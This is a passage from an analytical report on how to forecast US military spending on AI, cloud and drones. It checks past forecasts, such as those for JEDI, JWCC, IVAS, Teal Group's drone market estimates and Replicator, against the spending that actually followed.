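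The next request was for $961 billion, including $113 billion of one-time reconciliation funding. CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) compared the request with the plan for acquisition, which covers research and the purchase of equipment. The acquisition request was 21% higher than planned with the reconciliation money and 7.4% lower without it, so whether the plan was too low or too high depends on whether a forecaster counts that money. CBO suggests that the one-time money partly replaced regular funding.

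The Pentagon published no five-year plan with its 2026 request, so CBO had to assume that the increase would last one year, though it noted that it could also be a short buildup or a permanent change. A new plan, for 2027 to 2031, came out in April 2026. A White House budget chart from that month shows total defense spending, including some outside the Pentagon, falling from $1.5 trillion in 2027 to $1.28 trillion in 2028 and recovering only to $1.35 trillion by 2031, unless Congress approves more one-time money (Breaking Defense, 2026). The budget analyst Todd Harrison called this "more of a spike" than the steady buildup President Reagan planned in the 1980s (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *White House Unveils $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget. What Comes Next?*).

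The spike matters to AI vendors because much of the new money for autonomous weapons is in the one-time part. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for drones and other autonomous systems, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The administration requested up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A budget growing 20% a year would take about 30 years to rise that much.

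Only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget, and the office would have up to five years to commit the rest (Defense One, 2026). Forecasts that start from $226 million, $1 billion or $54.6 billion would therefore produce very different results. Spreading the one-time reconciliation money evenly over five years gives a more sensible figure of roughly $11 billion a year, but only if Congress approves the money. By August 2026, three of the four defense committees had released bills, and none of the bills addressed it, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026).

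The administration writes the plan partly to win support for its request, and it has little reason to predict that Congress will refuse or that its own policies will end. The typical error is to assume that today's priorities will continue. The administration that takes office in 2029 will write its first budget for fiscal 2030, so it could rewrite the last two years of the current plan.

### What companies tell courts and investors

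Companies know which contracts they are negotiating, and outsiders usually don't. But companies' estimates depend on the audience. For example, Anthropic gave its $500 million estimate of public-sector revenue in a lawsuit, where a high figure helped its case. Its later prospectus gave no such forecast. Investors can sue over misleading claims in a prospectus, which encourages companies to be cautious or vague.

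The most common mistake is to treat possible sales, such as the unsigned Pentagon contracts in Anthropic's estimate, as expected ones. Treating a contract's maximum value as expected spending is the same mistake on a larger scale. In July 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which Fortune Business Insights lists among the market's key developments. That would average $1 billion a year if the Army spent the full amount. The agreement also combined dozens of existing deals, so part of the money replaces revenue that Palantir already had.

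Anthropic's estimate is also weak as a forecast because it described what would happen without the ban, so sales after the ban can't show whether the company would have reached $500 million.

### Counting contracts

The budget-share estimate above drew on the newest of three keyword counts of federal AI contracts published through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. All three report obligations separately from potential value, which is what agencies would spend if they used every contract in full. Each study after the first adds only new contracts.

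| Study | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $675 million | $4.56 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The potential value of contracts is a poor guide to spending. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, reported that potential value had risen almost 1,200%. They also found 226 new contracts with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each, and none had any money obligated. They suspect officials entered the largest amount they had authority to sign for. Those contracts add up to about $4.1 billion, or 91% of the study's total potential value. Without them, potential value would have risen by only about 19%.

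Agencies may still place orders under these contracts, and the newest have had the least time to receive money. That could explain part of the fall from 74% to 8%, but it doesn't justify counting the full $91.8 billion as future revenue.

Obligations are more reliable, but their growth rate depends on which dates are used. The sevenfold annual rise calculated earlier uses dates from Denford and colleagues, which span about 20 months for the 2024 study. Larson and colleagues describe the same data as covering a single year, to August 2023, which makes the increase about fourfold.

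Other counts give different growth rates for similar years. Fortune (2024) found that the Pentagon had awarded about $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, 20% more than in 2021 and 2022. Time reported that the Pentagon's commitments in the Brookings count almost tripled between the first two studies, from $190 million to $557 million. Trade publications tend to use the largest available number. ExecutiveGov's *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* values that year's ten largest awards at $38.3 billion, more than five times what agencies had obligated under all the contracts in the latest Brookings study.

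Missing data pushes counts the other way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined 54 federal contracts with the AI company DataRobot and found that the Pentagon's were more likely than the Department of Homeland Security's to lack a reported payment amount. A forecaster who extends a trend from contract counts is therefore partly projecting changes in how officials describe and report purchases. Researchers have less to gain from a high number than firms that sell reports do, although dramatic growth attracts more attention than no growth.

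### What a forecast must specify

Market-research projections can't be checked against actual spending because no government publishes a total for "military AI". A forecaster who had relied on 360iResearch's earlier figure of $17.35 billion for 2025 could compare it only with other firms' estimates or with the same firm's new figure of $9.25 billion. Denford and colleagues expect federal AI spending growth to "remain sharp", which also can't be checked without a number.

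A forecast has to specify the stage of spending it covers, because the amount appropriated for a year can be far larger than the amount paid out that year. The administration asked for $350 billion in one-time reconciliation money for fiscal 2027. CBO (2026) estimates that if Congress approved it, the Pentagon would pay out only $15 billion of it in 2027, $102 billion in 2028 and $113 billion in 2029.

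It also needs a list of companies or a fixed rule for choosing them, since adding one drone maker can change the total by billions. It must give the period, in fiscal or calendar years, and say whether the amounts include inflation, which makes a noticeable difference over ten years. Someone then has to look up the answer, so the forecast should name a public record and the date on which to check it, because agencies correct their records and firms revise their estimates. For example, with invented numbers:

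> There is an 80% chance that USASpending.gov will show, on March 31, 2029, that the Pentagon obligated between $2 billion and $5 billion in current dollars to Palantir in fiscal 2028.

The range and the probability matter because a single number is almost always wrong and doesn't show whether the forecaster expected to miss by 5% or by half. A forecaster who makes many predictions with 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time. All six firms in the table above lead with a single figure for the end year, even though their figures differ by a factor of three.

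## Did past forecasts for defense IT and cloud spending come true?

Past forecasts of the Pentagon's spending on information technology (IT) and cloud computing are easier to check than forecasts of military AI spending. Five-year forecasts of the whole defense IT budget were off by 8% to 28%. Expectations for single contracts were far less accurate. The Pentagon has obligated between 0.01% and 11% of the maximum value of three of its best-known technology contracts, and the first winner lost the work on two of them.

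| Forecast | Year made | Amount | Outcome | Outcome as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense IT budget, fiscal 2008 | 2002 | $34.0 billion | about $37 billion | 110% |
| Defense IT budget, fiscal 2016 | 2010 | $40.3 billion | $36.9 billion | 92% |
| Defense IT budget, fiscal 2017 | 2011 | $35.0 billion | $40.4 billion | 115% |
| Defense IT budget, fiscal 2018 | 2012 | $33.7 billion | $42.5 billion | 126% |
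| Defense IT budget, fiscal 2019 | 2013 | $36.3 billion | $46.4 billion | 128% |
| Whole defense budget, fiscal 2021 | 2010 | $633 billion | $705.4 billion | 111% |
| Defense budget without war funding, fiscal 2018 | 2012 | $512 billion | $598.9 billion | 117% |
| JEDI cloud contract, ceiling over ten years | 2019 | $10 billion | $1 million | 0.01% |
| JEDI, Pentagon's estimate for the first two years | 2019 | $210 million | $1 million | 0.5% |
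| JWCC cloud contract, ceiling to June 2028 | 2022 | $9 billion | $1.0 billion by September 2026 | 11% |
| IVAS headsets, ceiling over about ten years | 2021 | $22.0 billion | $1.4 billion | 6% |
| IVAS, number of headsets | 2021 | 120,000 | about 10,000 | 8% |

The outcomes for contracts are obligations. For budgets, they are the amounts the Pentagon requested or Congress provided, which come before obligations in the spending process. The contract ceilings are not really forecasts, but news reports often treat them that way.

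### Five-year forecasts of the IT budget

The Government Electronics and Information Technology Association (GEIA), an industry group, forecast federal IT spending every autumn, and the TechAmerica Foundation later continued the series. The forecasters read budget documents and interviewed hundreds of officials, congressional staff and industry analysts. Their 2010 forecast was the 46th in the series.

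GEIA's forecast of defense IT spending from before the Iraq war was too low. It expected spending to rise from $26.6 billion in fiscal 2003 to $34 billion in fiscal 2008, or 5% a year (Washington Technology, *GEIA sees rapid IT growth*, 2002). Five years later, GEIA reported that spending had grown more than 7% a year, largely because of emergency war funding (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Impending change of administration expected to slow federal IT spending*, 2007). At 7% a year, defense IT spending would have reached about $37 billion in 2008. GEIA's forecast for all federal IT spending in 2008 was also about 10% too low.

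GEIA then expected war funding to fade. In 2007 it forecast that defense IT spending would shrink by 0.2% a year until 2013, and in 2008 it forecast flat spending until 2014, according to Nextgov's *IT spending to remain flat for next two fiscal years* (2008). Both forecasts were about right for four years. TechAmerica later put defense IT spending at $36.9 billion for 2011 and $38 billion for 2012, close to the 2008 level.

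In a more optimistic 2010 forecast, TechAmerica predicted that defense IT spending would grow 1.8% a year, to $40.3 billion in fiscal 2016, according to Washington Technology's *DOD cuts will slow overall fed IT spending growth* (2010). The Pentagon requested $36.93 billion for that year, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 IT President's Budget Request Overview*.

The main reason was the Budget Control Act of 2011, which the forecasters could not have known about. It capped defense and civilian spending and threatened automatic across-the-board cuts, known as sequestration, if Congress failed to agree on other savings. TechAmerica assumed in 2011 that Congress would avoid the full cuts (Washington Technology, *Survey*, 2011) and made a similar assumption a year later (Johnson, *Billions less in IT spending, experts predict*). The automatic cuts took effect in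 2013.

The 2011 forecast was too high for 2014 and too low for 2017. It projected that defense IT spending would fall gradually from $38 billion in 2012 to $35 billion in 2017, which implies about $37 billion for 2014. After the cuts, TechAmerica expected only $31.7 billion for 2014, according to Miller, a reporter for Federal News Radio. But by 2017 the budget had recovered to about $40.4 billion, as implied by C4ISRNET (2017), which reported a request of $42.5 billion for fiscal 2018 and described it as a 5.3% increase.

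TechAmerica's next two forecasts were the least accurate of the five. In 2012, with the cuts approaching, it expected defense IT to grow only 3% in five years, to $33.7 billion in 2018. In 2013, with the cuts in force, it expected $36.3 billion in 2019, but the Pentagon received $46.4 billion for IT that year, according to FedScoop.

Part of these two misses comes from a difference in definitions. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2014 IT President's Budget Request Overview* lists a fiscal 2013 IT budget of about $34.1 billion, while TechAmerica's figure was $32.7 billion. If the Pentagon's count was always 4% higher, the 2012 and 2013 forecasts were too low by 21% and 23% instead of 26% and 28%. The Pentagon's total also includes cyberspace operations and $9.3 billion of classified spending in fiscal 2018. If officials moved more programs into the IT category over these years,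 the true misses were even smaller.

Forecasts of the whole defense budget had the same error, and definitions matter much less for them. In 2012 TechAmerica expected a budget of $512 billion in fiscal 2018, not counting war funding. Bloomberg Government (2013) forecast about $500 billion, based on how far budgets had fallen after earlier wars. Congress provided $598.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2019 Defense Budget Request*, plus $65.9 billion for war. Both forecasts were too low despite their different methods, probably because both assumed that the decline under way in 2012 and 2013 would last.

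Research money, which pays for much new technology, beat expectations by more. TechAmerica's 2013 forecast predicted that the Pentagon's research budget would rise to only $69 billion by 2024. The Pentagon requested $106.6 billion, 54% more, for fiscal 2021, three years earlier. Forecasters of AI spending should expect larger errors than those in these IT forecasts, because AI is newer than most IT and depends more on research budgets.

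The Pentagon's own plans were not much better at predicting growth. According to C4ISRNET, the five-year plan that came with the fiscal 2018 request kept IT funding relatively consistent through 2022. One year later, the IT budget was 9% above that request.

In all these cases, forecasters mostly assumed that the politics of the year they were writing in would continue. Their five-year-ahead predictions fell from $40.3 billion in 2010 to $33.7 billion in 2012, just before spending began to rise. Forecasters in late 2026, when the administration has asked for a record $1.45 trillion, face the opposite risk of treating a peak as normal.

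### JEDI: a $10 billion contract that produced almost no spending

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) was the Pentagon's plan to buy cloud computing for the whole department from a single supplier. The contract had a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years, but the Pentagon guaranteed only $1 million in orders and could stop after two years. It expected to spend about $210 million in those two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Cloud Strategy and the JEDI Cloud Procurement* (2019). That was about $105 million a year, about a tenth of the ceiling's annual average.

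Many industry analysts expected Amazon, the market leader, to win the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract (Harney 2019, *Microsoft Wins $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract, Beating Amazon*). The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019 and obligated the guaranteed $1 million (Brody 2019, *Microsoft Wins $10B DoD JEDI Cloud Contract*). No larger JEDI payment appears in the Pentagon's announcements.

Before the JEDI award, Oracle and IBM protested the contract's single-supplier design to the Government Accountability Office, and Oracle then sued and lost. After the award, Amazon argued that President Trump's hostility to its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the decision. A court ruling in April 2021 allowed closer scrutiny of that claim, which would have caused more delay. The Pentagon canceled JEDI three months later, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*.

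The Department of Defense gave a different reason in *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, saying that its needs had changed and the technology had improved. Both explanations could be true, since the contract was designed for the 2018 market and the lawsuits kept the department waiting until 2021.

The military kept buying cloud services despite JEDI's failure. In 2020, for example, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center began using an Air Force program called Cloud One instead of waiting for JEDI. A forecaster who counted only JEDI would have expected $10 billion to go to one supplier, then recorded almost nothing and missed some spending that went through other contracts.

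### JWCC: orders are growing, but the ceiling is still far away

In December 2022 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), under which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for each order. JWCC has a $9 billion ceiling, and the Pentagon expected the work to finish in June 2028, according to Fortune (2022).

The orders grew quickly at first:

| Date | Total value of JWCC orders |
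|---|---|
| August 2023 | over $200 million |
| August 2024 | almost $1 billion |
| Early to mid-2025 | $2.7 billion |
| August 2025 | more than $3 billion |
| End of fiscal 2025 (September 2025) | more than $3.9 billion |

The first figure, from Defense News (2023), already matched what the Pentagon had expected to spend in JEDI's first two years. The others come, in order, from AFCEA's *The Military’s Cloud Sees Almost $1 Billion in Task Orders*, MeriTalk, DefenseScoop and Perez. Perez does not date the last total exactly, so the year is inferred from the plans the article describes.

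These totals are the orders' full value over their lifetime, which may be several years. The Pentagon had obligated only about $1 billion by September 2026, according to figures from the data firm GovTribe in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). That is 11% of the ceiling and about a quarter of the order value from a year earlier.

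Secrecy probably doesn't explain the gap between orders and obligations. A Pentagon official told a 2025 conference that about half of the order value was for unclassified work. That would be nearly $2 billion of the $3.9 billion total, so even if GovTribe's data left out every classified order, the obligations it shows would cover only about half of the unclassified work. The gap more likely exists because offices commit money for an order in stages, usually a year at a time.

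About two thirds of the contract's life had passed by September 2026. If the Pentagon keeps obligating money at its average pace of roughly $270 million a year, the total will reach about $1.5 billion by June 2028, or 17% of the ceiling. If it eventually pays for every order already placed, the total will be at least $3.9 billion, or 43%. The second figure is optimistic because agencies can cancel orders or leave options unused.

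JWCC spending provides a rough check on the two JEDI numbers. At $270 million a year, it is 2.6 times the Pentagon's estimate for JEDI and about a quarter of what the JEDI ceiling would have averaged. The Pentagon's estimate was too low, but it was closer than the ceiling. The estimate covered only JEDI's first two years, when spending on a new contract is usually at its lowest.

Amazon received 55% of the obligations under JWCC ($564 million), and Microsoft received 28% ($291 million). The analysts who had expected Amazon to win JEDI were wrong about the award but right that Amazon was in the strongest position. In 2021, the Pentagon claimed that only Amazon and Microsoft could meet its needs. It later gave contracts to Oracle and Google as well, but together they received 17% of the obligations.

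The Pentagon also buys cloud services outside JWCC. In early 2026 it awarded Amazon $581 million for Cloud One, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. That is slightly more than the total obligated to Amazon under JWCC. An estimate of the cloud market based only on JWCC would be too low, although the $581 million is the contract's value and the amount obligated may be smaller.

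The Pentagon is preparing a successor, the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. The larger part, Core, is for the biggest cloud providers and has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. A second contract, Premier, will cover smaller companies and other software and cloud services. The Pentagon plans to request bids for Premier in early 2027 and award contracts in the third quarter of that year.

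Core is already late. In August 2025 an official planned to request bids between January and March 2026 and choose winners early in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk. The request came in September 2026, at least five months late, with bids due on October 6. JEDI took a year from the bid deadline to an award, so a choice before the end of 2026 would be unusually fast. Core would have to average $2.2 billion a year to reach its $21.6 billion ceiling, eight times the pace of JWCC. Spending will probably exceed JWCC's pace because Core covers more kinds of software, but the ceiling is a poor guess at what the four current suppliers or their rivals will earn.

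### IVAS: the headset that changed hands

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens. It was meant to show soldiers maps, targets and night vision, and its software used machine learning. The Army hired Microsoft to develop it in 2018 and signed a production agreement in April 2021. GovConWire reported that Microsoft would deliver more than 120,000 headsets and could earn about $21.9 billion over ten years.

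Douglas Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, said publicly that the Army didn't expect to spend that much, according to Defense Daily's *Army Unlikely To Spend Full $22 Billion Under Current IVAS Production Deal*. Even so, people kept citing the figure. The Pentagon's inspector general warned in 2022 that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion, but it could have lost that much only by buying everything the agreement allowed.

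In tests of the headsets, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and they hit fewer targets with the first version than with their existing equipment, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*. The Army bought 5,000 of the first version in 2022 and 5,000 of the second in 2023. It later developed a third version that worked better, but said it would cost too much to produce in large numbers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the program's total cost at $1.8 billion and reports that nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage.

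The production agreement shows $1.39 billion in obligations, or 6% of its ceiling, according to HigherGov. The Army moved up the deadline for new orders by almost six years, from April 2032 to May 2026. The ceiling is still listed at $22.35 billion, slightly higher than when the Army signed the agreement, so a forecaster could not tell from the ceiling alone that the program had failed.

In April 2025 the Army let Microsoft transfer the contract to Anduril. The Army stopped testing and production that same month, so Anduril took over an agreement with almost no future orders, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. HigherGov now lists Anduril as the recipient of the agreement and its $1.39 billion, although Microsoft did nearly all of the work. A search for Anduril's defense contracts could therefore overstate its past sales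 by more than its 2024 revenue.

Anduril did win part of the replacement program, Soldier Borne Mission Command. It received $159 million to build prototypes, while the startup Rivet received $195 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). The two awards equal 1.6% of the IVAS ceiling. The Army has not said how much it plans to spend on the full program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

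### Totals, timing or the company?

Forecasts of which company would be paid were the least accurate. An investor who counted the JEDI and IVAS ceilings as future income for Microsoft in 2021 would have expected $32 billion. Microsoft has received at most about $2.1 billion (7% of that) from JEDI, IVAS and JWCC combined, assuming it received all of the IVAS program's spending.

Timing was the next largest source of error. The Pentagon picked a supplier for its department-wide cloud in 2019 but had no working contract until December 2022. It planned to give soldiers the third version of IVAS in late 2025 but will now start again with prototypes. Delays like these are common because an agency must go through several stages before it can place large orders. They cause the most error in one-year forecasts, since the money may still arrive later.

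Forecasts of total spending were the most accurate. The IT forecasts missed by about 17% on average after five years, even though the period they covered included a war, a financial crisis and automatic budget cuts. One reason is that errors about individual companies partly cancel out. When Microsoft lost the JEDI cloud contract, Amazon gained, and the Pentagon's total cloud spending changed much less than either company's share. AI companies' combined share of the defense budget should therefore be easier to forecast than any one vendor's share of revenue.

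Three contracts are a small sample, and two of them are famous partly because they went wrong. Agencies probably spend a larger share of the ceiling on ordinary contracts. Still, the 6% for IVAS and 11% for JWCC are close to the 8% of ceilings that agencies had obligated under the AI contracts in the latest Brookings count, which includes many less famous contracts.

In 2026 the U.S. Army announced a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion for Anduril, the largest recent award to a drone maker. If the Army spent the full amount evenly over ten years, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year, or half of its estimated 2026 revenue. If the Army instead obligates between 6% of the ceiling, as it did with IVAS, and 17%, the share JWCC is on course to reach, Anduril will receive an average of between $120 million and $340 million a year.

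## Did past forecasts for military drone spending come true?

Forecasts of military drone spending have missed in both directions. Forecasts made around 2010, near the peak of the war in Afghanistan, overestimated spending a few years later by roughly 20% to 25%. Those made during the budget cuts of 2013 and 2014 were 25% to 50% too low. Forecasts of the number of drones have been much less accurate than forecasts of spending. Only a small part of the money was for AI. About 7% of the Pentagon's fiscal 2018 drone request was for autonomy, swarming and teamwork between drones and crewed vehicles.

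| Forecast | Year made | Amount | Outcome | Outcome as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World drone spending, 2015 | 2010 | about $8 billion | $6.4 billion | about 80% |
| Pentagon drone budget, fiscal 2013 | 2010 | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion | 100% |
| Pentagon drone budget, fiscal 2014 | 2010 | $5.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 79% |
| Pentagon drone budget, fiscal 2015 | 2010 | $5.8 billion | $4.9 billion | 85% |
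| Pentagon drone budget, fiscal 2013 to 2018 | 2013 | $22.8 billion | about $33.6 billion | 147% |
| US unmanned aircraft budget, fiscal 2015 to 2017 | 2014 | $10.9 billion | $14.1 billion | 130% |
| Replicator, drones delivered in two years | 2023 | "multiple thousands" | hundreds | under 50% |
| Ukrainian drones, 2024 | 2023 | 1 million | over 1.5 million | over 150% |

The Pentagon outcomes are amounts that Congress provided, except for fiscal 2018, which is a request.

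### Teal Group's forecasts of the world market

The Teal Group, an aerospace research firm, published a new ten-year forecast of world drone spending every year in this period. The total was close to $55 billion in the 2008 edition (SpaceWar, *Teal Predicts UAV Market Will Reach Nearly 55 Billion Dollars*, 2007) and $62 billion in the next (Shephard Media, *Teal Group Predicts Worldwide UAV Market Will Total Over $62 Billion*). Teal Group (2010) raised it to just over $80 billion, and the firm's analysts Zaloga and Rockwell (2011) reported a total of $94 billion in *UAV Market Set for 10 Years of Growth*. The total then leveled off, at $89 billion in the 2012 edition (DefenceTalk) and $91 billion in Teal Group's *World Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Systems* (2014).

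| Edition | Spending at the start | Spending after a decade | Ten-year total | Implied spending in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.4 billion | $7.3 billion | $55 billion | about $6 billion |
| 2009 | $4.4 billion | $8.7 billion | $62 billion | about $7 billion |
| 2010 | $4.9 billion | $11.5 billion | $80 billion | about $8 billion |
| 2011 | $5.9 billion | $11.3 billion | $94 billion | about $8 billion |
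| 2014 | $6.4 billion | $11.5 billion | $91 billion | $6.4 billion |

The last column assumes steady growth between each edition's first and last year, except for 2014, where the figure is Teal's own. By that measure the oldest forecast, from 2008, came closest. Spending grew much faster than it projected until 2011, then slowed and ended up near the original path. Teal's analysts raised their forecasts while the war was driving purchases up, so the 2010 and 2011 editions projected that a temporary boom would last a decade.

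Teal Group's outlook for military drone spending hardly changed between its 2014 and 2015 editions, although their headline totals cover different things. The 2014 total of $91 billion included research and was almost entirely military. Teal Group (2015) forecast $93 billion of drone production, including consumer drones for the first time, and a further $30 billion of military research. It put the military share of the 2015 market at 72%, which would make military production about $67 billion and the military total, with research, about $97 billion. The 2014 total would be roughly $101 billion if it included the jet-powered combat drones that Teal listed separately.

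Later estimates of what militaries actually spent can also mislead if they leave out research. ExecutiveGov summarized an article that put world drone spending at $4.9 billion in 2018 and also quoted a Teal analyst. The Pentagon alone requested $4.9 billion for unmanned aircraft that year, so the world figure almost certainly excludes research. Teal's 2010 edition also put spending at $4.9 billion, which would suggest no growth in eight years, and its 2014 edition forecast $8.4 billion for fiscal 2018. The 2014 edition's separate forecast of drone deliveries, which excludes research, was $4.5 billion for 2018, about 9% below the later estimate.

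Teal's 2014 forecast for the United States was too low. It projected $10.9 billion for research and procurement of unmanned aircraft from fiscal 2015 to 2017. Congress provided about $14.1 billion, according to *Drones in the Defense Budget* (Gettinger 2017), a study from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone. Gettinger's count is broader and includes construction, but construction for all drones came to only $0.5 billion over those years. Teal's analysts had assumed there would be no new major regional war, though they warned that one was "quite likely" and named Syria and Iraq as examples. US forces began bombing the Islamic State in both countries later in 2014.

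Teal was unusually open about this kind of risk. In its 2014 report, it compared its forecast to "impressionism" rather than "realism" and declined to extrapolate from past growth because the market was too new for that to mean much. Its analysts instead estimated what each country was likely to buy, which still depends on guessing which wars will happen.

### The Pentagon's own plans

US military spending on drones rose from $284 million in fiscal 2000 to $3.3 billion in fiscal 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012). Officials planned for further growth and expected to need more than $24 billion for unmanned aircraft from 2010 through 2015, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010). The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* has a year-by-year plan from the same budget cycle that also covers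 ground and sea drones.

The plan for fiscal 2013 matched Gettinger's count of actual budgets almost exactly, at $5.5 billion. The match was partly luck, because the plan put about two thirds of the money into buying drones, while more than half of the actual budget went to research. The plan called for $5.5 billion in fiscal 2014 and $5.8 billion in fiscal 2015, but Congress provided $4.4 billion and $4.9 billion.

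The drop followed the end of the war in Iraq, the drawdown in Afghanistan and the automatic budget cuts of 2013. The Pentagon bought 1,211 unmanned aircraft in fiscal 2012 and 288 the next year, and asked for only 54 in fiscal 2014, according to FAS's *Pentagon Drone Programs Taper Off (and New Military Doctrine)*. A forecaster counting aircraft would have seen a 96% fall, but most of those bought in 2012 were Ravens, small planes that soldiers launch by hand. The total drone budget fell 19% between fiscal 2013 and 2014.

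Pentagon planners then underestimated drone spending. In December 2013 they concluded that drone budgets had peaked and projected $22.8 billion for research and procurement from fiscal 2013 through 2018, with annual spending falling to $3.7 billion in the last year. Gettinger found that the military was on course to spend $10.8 billion more than projected. The fiscal 2018 request was $6.97 billion, 88% above the amount planned for that year.

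Some of this gap comes from definitions. Gettinger went through more than 400 budget lines, including ones for defenses against drones and for autonomy research, which the Pentagon may not have counted. Without those two categories, the fiscal 2018 request was still about $6.1 billion, 65% above the plan. Gettinger's own counts also differ. *Drone Spending in the Fiscal Year 2017 Defense Budget* (Gettinger, 2016) put the fiscal 2017 request at about $4.5 billion, while the figures in the 2017 study imply about $5.6 billion.

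The rest of the gap has two main causes. First, in 2015 the Air Force and Army expected to buy no new Reapers or Gray Eagles, their main armed drones, in fiscal 2018. They later requested 27, mostly with war funding, because commanders relied on these aircraft in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Second, the 2013 plan set research funding at half of procurement funding by fiscal 2018, but the request included slightly more for research than for procurement.

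The Congressional Budget Office did better by giving a range. In June 2011 it estimated that the Pentagon's plans for about 730 medium-sized and large drones would cost about $37 billion through 2020, according to DefenceTalk's *Policy Options for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2011). It expected $4.6 billion in fiscal 2012 and between $3.7 billion and $5.7 billion in each later year, Air Force Magazine's *Trading Places on UAVs* (2011) reported. Gettinger's figures for unmanned aircraft run from $3.7 billion to $5.5 billion between fiscal 2013 and 2018, all within the forecast range. However, the range was fairly wide, and his count includes small drones, which helps keep his totals from falling below it.

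An even simpler rule, that drones get a constant share of the budget, would have worked in those years. Drones took between 2.8% and 3.4% of the Pentagon's combined budget for procurement, research and construction every year from fiscal 2013 to 2018, through both the cuts and the recovery. Drone spending mostly rose and fell with the whole defense budget. The rule has limits, though. *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request* (Gettinger, 2018) reports a fiscal 2019 request of $9.39 billion, a quarter more than the year before. And the $54.6 billion that the administration wants for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in fiscal 2027 equals about 7% of the whole procurement and research request.

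### Replicator: thousands promised, hundreds delivered

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a program to counter China's larger forces by fielding "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for Replicator over two years, or roughly 0.06% of its budget each year, so the program would have been a tiny part of defense spending even if it had met every goal.

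Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion. The exact number is classified, so outsiders can't calculate how far short the program fell.

Officials gave little warning. Hicks said in August 2024 that Replicator was on track, and in June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that it had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands. Both had reasons to present the program as a success.

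The miss was smaller for a forecaster of company revenue than the delivery count suggests. T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase, said that the Pentagon had put thousands more drones on contract and that they were still being produced when he left in mid-2025, according to Aviation Today (2025). If so, much of the money was delayed rather than lost. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600 attack drone, told investors in December 2024 that its Replicator deliveries had begun, so a forecast of its sales could have been roughly right in the same year that the forecast of fielded drones failed.

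The Washington Times (2025) reported that Replicator's supporters also argue its larger purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. That may be true, but nobody set a numerical target for it in 2023, so it can't count as a forecast that came true. In November 2025 the Pentagon said it had moved all of Replicator to DAWG, then a new group within Special Operations Command. Anyone following Replicator's budget line from year to year would see it disappear at that point and need to look for the same drones under another name.

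### The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon's next attempt has clearer targets. The Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion, two-year effort to buy small one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets. It has four phases, called "gauntlets", in which vendors compete for orders. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* sets out the plan:

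| | First phase (February to July 2026) | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 12 | 5 |
| Drones ordered | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Price per drone | $5,000 | $2,300 |
| Total cost | $150 million | $345 million |

Orders have roughly followed the plan so far. On June 18, 2026, the Pentagon said that 30,000 drones were "being delivered" and that it would order 60,000 more in September (RTTNews, *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*, 2026). It announced the winners of the second competition in September and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026).

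Deliveries are harder to judge because the Pentagon has not published a running total. On the day of the June announcement, Edwards (2026) reported in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* that the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services. Unless the first batch was very large, most of the 30,000 drones were still to come about six weeks before the phase was due to end. Hegseth's goal of hundreds of thousands of drones by 2027 will depend mainly on the two later phases.

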